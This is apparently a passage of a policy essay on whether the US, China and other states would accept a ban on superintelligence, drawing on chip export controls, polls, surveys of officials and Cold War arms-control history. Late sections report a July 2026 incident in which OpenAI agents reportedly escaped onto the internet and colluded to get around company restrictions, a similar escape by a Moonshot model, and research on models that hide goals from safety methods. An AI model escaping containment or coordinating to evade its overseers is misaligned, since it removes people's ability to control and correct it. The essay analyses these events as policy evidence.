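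Bessent said Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy with a license. The H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same computing power, so it would count as roughly one H100-equivalent under the MIRI draft.

The American government has repeatedly tightened and loosened its limits on chip sales to China. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. The November 2026 rules tightened access again. A leader who saw Chinese superintelligence as a mortal danger would be very unlikely to allow sales of better chips in return for revenue. The sales make more sense if Trump mainly saw AI as a commercial contest, or if he thought China's dependence on American chips was worth more than the computing power China gained.

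China has not rushed to buy the H200. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" as Chinese companies try to build their own chip supply, in which he thinks they are "probably many years behind". Bessent has a political interest in that estimate, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's largest data center, which has 7% of the capacity of the biggest American one. Refusing good chips while waiting for domestic ones slows China down now, which suggests that Beijing cares more about being independent later than about catching up this year.

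A complete Chinese chip supply chain would make a ban harder to maintain in the long run. The MIRI draft would use access to chips to persuade countries to join, and would rely on a short list of factories to keep count of the chips. If China could make its own chips, that access would be less persuasive and the count would be more complicated. American controls slow China down now, but they also give it a reason to build that supply chain sooner.

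In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict deploying certain models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese AI through websites and apps, and technology that developers have already made public is exempt. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Controls like these could one day help keep dangerous models from spreading, but as drafted they protect a Chinese asset and would not stop a Chinese company from building a more powerful system at home.

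Both states are also investing in the chip industry. China set up a 344 billion yuan chip fund in 2024, worth about $47 billion, and a 60 billion yuan AI fund in early 2025. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in August 2025. Chips have many uses, so these investments don't prove that either government wants superintelligence. But they raise the cost of a later ban, because a state that owns part of the industry would lose money by restricting it.

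### Other governments

Putin said in November 2025 that, as a matter of sovereignty, Russia must not depend on foreign AI models, and he called for a national task force to develop its own. Russia is unlikely to build superintelligence soon, because its economy is barely a tenth the size of China's and sanctions bar most of its companies from trade with the West. Falling computing costs could change that. A government that sees foreign models as a threat to its independence is also unlikely to accept a ban that foreigners would supervise.

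India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, acknowledged in Paris in 2025 that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but he stressed access to AI for poorer countries. India's government has committed about $1.2 billion to a national AI program. India could see a ban as another unequal treaty if it limited chips everywhere but let rich countries keep their existing systems.

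The Gulf states have money and energy, and they want to become centers of AI. Saudi Arabia launched a state-owned AI company, Humain, in May 2025. That same month, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a plan for a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. At one kilowatt per H100, the finished campus could run about 5 million H100-equivalents, which at half their top speed would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in less than three days. American companies would operate much of the campus, which would give the US government some control. Still, a campus this large would make the UAE another government whose cooperation a ban needs.

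The European Union has the strictest AI rules of any large economy. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk. The Act allows such models, but their developers must assess and reduce dangers that include loss of control. In Paris, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the AI race was far from over and announced a €20 billion fund for giant AI data centers. Other governments also put opportunity first. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for a future of AI based on innovation and "fair competition", among other things.

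### The companies' slowdowns

The most striking restraint of 2026 came from companies. By July, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders had backed the *Pacing the Frontier* appeal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back development.

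Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". In the reported remarks, he did not tie the slowdown to a particular Chinese achievement, but his warning suggests that such an achievement would end it. Altman wrote that no amount of "American competitive pressure" should justify recklessness. Read literally, that covers pressure from Anthropic or Google but leaves open what a Chinese lead might justify.

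A slowdown on these terms can only be temporary. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up if the United States stopped. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies kept up the old American pace, that lead would last a year. At three-quarters speed, it would last two years. After that, American companies would have to accept second place or speed up unless Chinese companies slowed down too, which only governments can arrange.

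It is also hard to tell how much anyone slowed down. In October METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The company might have gone even faster without the slowdown, but outsiders can't check that. They would face the same difficulty with a government that promised to slow down voluntarily.

Even so, the announcements are better evidence of worry than most speeches, because a company that slows down can lose customers and investors. The motives may also be self-interested. A company under public attack may want to look responsible, and a company in the lead may welcome rules that its competitors find harder to meet. A ban would require a slowdown that hurt companies too much for these motives to explain it.

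### Has any government called building the greater risk?

In their reported remarks at the Washington and Shenzhen summits, neither Trump nor Xi said that building superintelligence is riskier than not building it. Some official may have said so elsewhere, but it is neither government's public position.

Trump's statements suggest the opposite. In September he told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and played down the need to slow down. In the payoff model, this means a large prize for the winner and a poor outcome for the loser. His phrase "almost completely good" implies a low chance of catastrophe. If Trump meant both statements, he would probably build superintelligence even if he trusted Xi to hold back.

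Xi's position is less clear. He said in Washington that both countries had the responsibility to ensure that AI was "always under human control". Taken seriously, this rules out releasing a system that nobody can control, but it allows building one that its makers believe they can control, and every government that builds superintelligence will believe that. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi also called AI one of the "engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged Asia-Pacific economies to use it to upgrade their industries. His statements are consistent with either a conditional halt or a careful race, but they don't support the claim that China would give up superintelligence permanently.

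The 22 countries behind the UN declaration came closer in tone to calling for a ban, but they too asked for control rather than abstention. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both powers want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

### Why public statements are weak evidence of private belief

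Leaders address several audiences when they talk about AI. Trump spoke to Asia-Pacific leaders at APEC, to American voters on television, and to Xi in private, and on a single day he both promised to block controls and praised guardrails. American officials also disagree with each other. Bessent, for example, had to play down his differences with the commerce secretary over chip restrictions. There may be no single American view of AI to infer from a speech.

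Leaders also have reasons to mislead. James Fearon argued in 1995 that governments can end up at war because each has private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, and the same holds for bargaining over AI. A president who privately feared superintelligence might hide it, because a rival who noticed the fear could demand more in a deal. Admitting it could also frighten investors. A leader with no such fear might preach caution in the hope of slowing a competitor or winning friends abroad. China gives up little by calling for cooperation, and it does so while courting other countries with free AI models.

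A government's call for human control of AI is weak evidence that it would accept a ban, because the phrase is popular and commits it to nothing. As a made-up example, suppose there is a 30% chance that a government is worried enough to accept a ban. A worried government would call for human control 90% of the time, and an unworried one would do so 70% of the time. Hearing the call should then raise the estimate from 30% to only about 36%.

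Suppose the government caps its own companies' training runs and lets foreign inspectors check. A worried government might do this 40% of the time and an unworried one 5%. Seeing it should raise the estimated probability that the government is worried to 77%. If the government doesn't do it, the estimate falls only to 21%, because most worried governments wouldn't do it either.

Chip controls are ambiguous evidence that a government fears a catastrophe, because a government that wants to win the race has just as much reason to keep chips from its rival. Bessent expressed the desire to win when he called the American technological lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. A government's restrictions on its own laboratories would be much harder to explain as an attempt to win.

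A leader may race to build superintelligence despite fearing it. In the payoff model, a leader who puts the danger at 30% prefers a reliable ban to building alone, but races if they expect the rival to build. Outside observers can't distinguish that leader from one who sees no danger. Trump and Xi could both be more afraid of superintelligence than they admit and still behave as they have in 2026, each waiting for proof that the other would stop.

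## What changes leaders' minds about catastrophic risk

A leader who would race today could later accept a ban if they came to fear superintelligence more or trust the other side more. Researchers have studied voters' views on AI much more than leaders' views. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found only one earlier study of American policymakers' views on AI, a survey of 690 local officials about technology such as autonomous vehicles.

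The table ranks the evidence by how much it reveals about the people who would decide on a ban.

| Rank | Evidence | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaders who changed course on nuclear weapons | Real leaders made real decisions | Few cases, with disputed causes |
| 2 | Reactions to the July 2026 incident | A real warning about AI | Recent, and other events happened at the same time |
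| 3 | Briefings of legislators | Real politicians took a public position | Signing a statement costs little |
| 4 | Surveys of officials and experts | The respondents are close to power | They show opinions, not what changed them |
| 5 | Simulation exercises | Experienced people decide under pressure | The designers choose how dangerous AI is |
| 6 | Public polls and survey experiments | Large samples, and sometimes random assignment | Voters do not negotiate treaties |

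### What voters want

Americans favor restraint in nearly every recent poll, but the share who favor a ban depends on the alternatives offered. In September 2026 the pollster Data for Progress asked over 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans. The question combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with the permanent ban on superintelligence, so the result doesn't show how many people wanted the ban to be permanent.

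In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters had to choose between pairs of policies. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose among four options for what AI companies should do, and slowing down was the most popular.

| Choice offered | For stopping | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The Sanders and Casar bill, or no bill (Common Dreams) | 68% | 25% |
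| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 63% | 17% |
| Stopping until safety can be evaluated, or slowing down (Quinnipiac University) | 30% | 47% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards (AI Policy Institute) | 21% | 66% |

Many voters will apparently accept a ban if the alternative is no rules at all, but they would prefer strict standards. The AI Policy Institute asked about a very broad ban, covering every system more powerful than today's. A ban on superintelligence alone might get more support. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence at all.

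A conditional halt is more popular. The AI Policy Institute found that 82% of respondents thought companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that people can control it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

Rivalry with China weakens this support without removing it. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, in which a majority preferred stricter regulation even when respondents were told that the United States might lose its lead as a result. Yet RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports strong support for American leadership among 2,000 people, so many voters evidently want both. In an older poll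 by America's New Majority Project, the share who wanted AI developed as fast as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, after respondents considered the threat of Chinese leadership, but half still preferred limits.

Chinese opinion looks much less favorable to a halt than American opinion, though the evidence is poor. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports on an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. Of these students, 43% opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems and 35% supported it, whereas about 60% of Americans had supported one in an earlier poll. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites a 2026 report in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents thought AI was more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. The magazine warns that optimism and fear can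 look the same to outsiders in a country that remembers the mass layoffs of the 1990s. Students at two elite universities may also think very differently from party leaders.

Few experiments have tested which arguments or treaty terms change people's minds. CISSM, a security research center at the University of Maryland, had Americans hear arguments for and against a treaty that would ban lethal autonomous weapons and have an international agency enforce the ban. Afterwards 74% were in favor, down from 81% in 2024, with almost no difference between the parties. So most people can still support an enforced ban after hearing the arguments against it, at least for weapons they already find frightening.

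There is less evidence that vivid scenarios persuade people. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a scenario in which China's AI has begun to improve itself and advisers unanimously recommend an American military strike. Two small randomized experiments, with 79 Americans in total, tested a crisis scenario of this kind and an exercise about whom to trust with superintelligence. Neither significantly changed attitudes to cooperation, which were already favorable. But with about 20 people in each group, an experiment would usually miss any effect smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, which is already large for a short survey.

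### What officials and legislators think

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April 30 and July 15 for *AI and the Future of National Security*. Most (87%) had worked for the US government, and half had done so for at least ten years. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, supported the project.

The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But most put the chance of AI causing human extinction within fifty years below 1%, and only 26% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050. These practitioners evidently think people could lose control of an AI system without a disaster following. Their estimates, like Hinton's and Bengio's, also cover futures in which nobody builds superintelligence.

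Fifty-six people gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and a limit on how much risk society should accept. About 34 of them (61%) put the risk at or above their own limit. Yet there was no general support for stopping. Across the whole survey, 32% leaned toward safety over speed, 29% toward speed, and 38% wanted a balance. A majority (61%) backed arms control for AI-enabled weapons, but respondents rated international coordination as the least effective of the safeguards they were asked about. They also saw no established process for making a decision after a warning sign of lost control, so a president could receive a good warning from such officials and still have no plan to follow.

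Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses from foreign policy experts, mostly in North America, collected from April to June 2026. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make international rules more coherent, and only 9% expected it to have minimal consequences. Yet more than 80% still expected the rules to be fragmented in 2035. Either they did not expect a serious accident by then, or they expected rivalry to outweigh its effect.

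The best evidence on legislators comes from ControlAI's campaign in Britain. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza) counts 125 politicians who signed the campaign's statement within sixteen months. The campaign began with no contacts in Parliament and had about three full-time staff for this work. Among briefed politicians who did not already support the campaign, about 48.5% signed. The writers disclose a conflict of interest, since they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

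This is an impressive rate, but politicians who accept a briefing may be easier to persuade than those who decline. The statement warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but it calls only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, not a ban. One supporter, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, has gone further by introducing a bill against superintelligence, although Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

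Most of the signatories have no executive power. While ControlAI was briefing them, AI companies and their supporters met with ministers at least 530 times, and ControlAI did so about once. American leaders hear from the industry too. ABC News reports that the heads of OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX attended the White House state dinner during Xi's visit in September.

Briefings may work partly because the ideas are new to the listener. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety ideas were also the least concerned. This could also be because people who already worry are more likely to read about safety.

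### What players do in simulations

In a simulation exercise, people play governments or companies and respond to events that the organizers invent. One of the largest collections of AI exercises comes from Intelligence Rising, a game about an AI race. In a 2024 paper, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on 43 sessions held over four years. They found that AI races were destabilizing. Players reached international agreements but had trouble keeping them robust, and unexpected crises sometimes changed the game's course dramatically.

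In RAND's 2025 Robot Insurgency exercise, players acted as senior American officials during a wave of cyberattacks. Their response depended heavily on who or what they thought was responsible. A government has reason to retaliate if the attacker is a foreign state, but to ask its rivals for help if it is an AI system that nobody controls. After a real incident, leaders might have to choose between these responses before investigators had identified the attacker.

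The results of older war games varied widely. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied declassified American games from 1958 to 1972 and found that experienced players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In Proud Prophet, a secret 1983 exercise that included the real US defense secretary, attempts at limited nuclear strikes led to a simulated war that killed about half a billion people. The strategist Paul Bracken, who was involved, credits the exercise with making the Reagan administration more cautious.

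If Bracken is right, a simulation can change a leader's mind by showing that a favorite plan doesn't work. It is much less useful for predicting whether leaders would accept a ban. The organizers decide whether the AI in the game is dangerous, while real leaders would mainly be arguing about that. Players also know that the game has no real consequences, so agreeing to stop won't lose them an election or a fortune.

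### Kennedy and Khrushchev after Cuba

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

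The Cuban Missile Crisis probably helped bring about the 1963 test ban treaty, but historians dispute how much. Talks had started in 1958, and radioactive fallout had already made testing unpopular. Khrushchev was also quarreling with China, which gave him another reason to want calmer relations with the West.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty became possible partly because the negotiators left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check. These tests can look like earthquakes, so the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but Khrushchev would allow no more than three. The final treaty banned only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory with its own instruments. A ban on superintelligence can't so easily exempt what is hardest to detect, because small hidden projects are the main danger in the long run.

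Some Soviet officials drew the opposite lesson from the fright that led to the hotline. The diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American counterpart that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviets again. The Soviet Union responded by expanding its arsenal from a few dozen long-range missiles in 1962 to more than a thousand by 1970.

### Reagan after the 1983 war scare

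Reagan took office as a fierce critic of the Soviet Union. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". That autumn the Pentagon briefed him on its plans for nuclear war. In November NATO practiced the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on alert. Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer working secretly for Britain, reported that Moscow seriously feared a surprise attack.

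In January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev came to power, Reagan gave a softer speech that stressed the two countries' common interest in avoiding war. The political scientist Beth Fischer argues that the war scare caused this change. Skeptics point out that Reagan had long disliked nuclear weapons, that his secretary of state had been pressing for talks since early 1983, and that an election was coming. The historian Simon Miles doubts that Able Archer brought the world close to war at all.

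Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn that many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of America. A leader who believes that a rival is frightened has less reason to treat all of the rival's precautions as tricks, so this discovery can help even if the leader's estimate of the danger stays the same. On AI, an American president might learn more from a reliable report of what Xi tells his advisers in private than from another public warning by scientists.

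### Gorbachev and nuclear winter

In 1983 American and Soviet scientists calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests far from the fighting, an effect they called nuclear winter. It implied that even a successful first strike might destroy the attacker. People who believe superintelligence would be uncontrollable think that winning the AI race might likewise destroy the winner.

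Gorbachev said in 2000 that the nuclear winter models had been "a great stimulus" to act. He had scientists he trusted, including the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, and Soviet researchers had run their own calculations. But this is a politician's recollection many years later. It is hard to say how much the models influenced him, because the Soviet economy could hardly afford the arms race and the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986 had given him direct experience of radioactive contamination. By 1986, some American climate scientists had also found milder effects than the first models did.

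The same science had much less effect on American policy. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter strengthened the case for what it was already doing, including research on missile defense.

All three leaders had other reasons to make the changes that the warnings encouraged. Kennedy had already sought a test ban, Reagan disliked nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev needed to cut military spending. A frightening event or a trusted scientist probably made them act sooner and go further. None of them gave up nuclear weapons, and the number of warheads in the world kept rising until 1986. A leader who now wants to build superintelligence would have to change course more than these three did to accept a ban, although giving up a weapon that nobody has yet is easier than disarming.

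### The July 2026 incident

The breach of Hugging Face gave governments a warning about AI itself. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. One message read "We should obey collective". OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this.

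Within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, members of a US House subcommittee requested a briefing from the company and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. Sanders and Casar then used the incident to justify their bill. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. According to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), the UN scientific panel's warning about failing safeguards followed directly from the breach.

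Public opinion changed little after the incident. In late September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In March the figure was 55%, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). So the largest recorded rise came before the incident, when people were worried about jobs and education.

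Fear of extinction may have grown more, but the polls that suggest this asked different questions. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that most Americans did not see AI as an existential threat. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac University that they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A person can be somewhat concerned about a threat they consider unlikely, so comparing the polls doesn't show whether fear grew. Even in September, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about autonomous agents.

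The effects of the breach are also hard to separate from those of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their slowdowns that month, about two months after the breach. Coxon's accusations might have attracted less attention if AI agents had not recently escaped from a test, so the two events may have reinforced each other.

The great powers did not change their main positions. Trump still rejected international control of AI, and his summits with Xi produced talks but no limits on either country's strongest systems. The incident put loss of control on the agenda but did not lead either government to publicly accept a halt.

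### Why a warning may fail

Warning leaders that a technology is dangerous also tells them that it is powerful, which can make them want it. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to speed up the Soviet bomb program. A general who reads that AI agents broke into a company without human help may want such agents before an enemy has them.

Opinion research offers some support for the idea that fear of AI could lead leaders to race to build it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. This is only a correlation, and people who think AI is powerful might expect both more danger and more military value, but a frightened leader who expected both could still decide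 to race.

Leaders can also blame a careless rival for an accident. After Chernobyl, Western governments could point out that the Soviet reactor had a worse design than their own reactors, and most kept their nuclear plants running. A Chinese official could treat the July incident as a failure of OpenAI's management. That excuse weakened in August, when WIRED reported that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot had also escaped containment, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note.

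How much a warning should change a leader's mind depends on how much more likely the warning would be if the danger were real than if it weren't. Suppose a leader puts the chance that superintelligence would be uncontrollable at 10%. To raise that estimate to 30%, new evidence has to be about 3.9 times as likely if superintelligence is uncontrollable as if it isn't.

An escape from a badly secured test probably falls well short of that. If the leader thinks such an escape had a 90% chance of happening in the dangerous world and a 70% chance in the safe one, the estimate should rise only from 10% to about 12.5%. Passing 30% would take six independent warnings of this strength. Repeated escapes caused by the same poor security would not be independent, and if nobody died in them, leaders could even conclude that such incidents are survivable.

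### Evidence that a distrustful government could check

A government has good reason to doubt a warning about AI from a rival that would benefit if the government stopped building it. It can more easily trust an experiment that its own scientists have repeated. For example, researchers might claim that a certain kind of training produces systems that behave well in tests while hiding a different goal, and that known safety methods fail to remove that goal. American and Chinese teams could each test the claim by training such systems on their own chips, using published methods and downloadable models.

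The researchers should write down beforehand what results they expect and what results would count against their view. If a result had an 80% chance of appearing in the dangerous world and a 10% chance in the safe one, seeing it would raise a leader's estimate that we live in the dangerous world from 10% to 47%. The result would be more convincing if the failure got worse as models became more capable, because a government could then estimate where the trend was heading without building superintelligence. That estimate could still be wrong, because a trend in weaker systems may not continue in stronger ones, and nobody can test a superintelligence before it exists.

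Incident reports would have to improve too. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask what instructions the agents in the July and August incidents received, since a badly worded test can make a model look rebellious. They also found that the companies' reports differed in detail and rigor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that policymakers set up systems for leading developers to report evidence about shared risks. If outside investigators could examine the full logs, a foreign government would not have to rely on a company's summary.

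Who makes the argument also matters. Chinese leaders are more likely to listen to Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists, than to an American company. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yao's warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. These statements show that Chinese leaders can hear the argument from scientists at home, but not that they accept it.

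Joint technical panels have worked before, with limits. In 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva for about seven weeks and agreed on a network of stations to detect nuclear tests. Their agreement helped start a temporary halt to testing. Later American data suggested that underground tests were harder to detect than the panel had thought, and Soviet negotiators suspected the data were politically motivated. For a panel on AI, both governments would need to agree in advance on how it could revise its conclusions.

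Direct measurement later did more to build trust. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let a private American group place earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. Two years later, each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 they ratified two older treaties limiting the size of underground explosions. For AI, each country's experts could begin by testing a model the other country had chosen, in a laboratory both could inspect.

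Such a panel could settle whether a safety method fails, but not how much risk a country should take. The panel would therefore be more useful if the two governments first agreed which results would trigger a halt. Otherwise each could accept the panel's findings and still argue that its own engineers would solve the problem in time.
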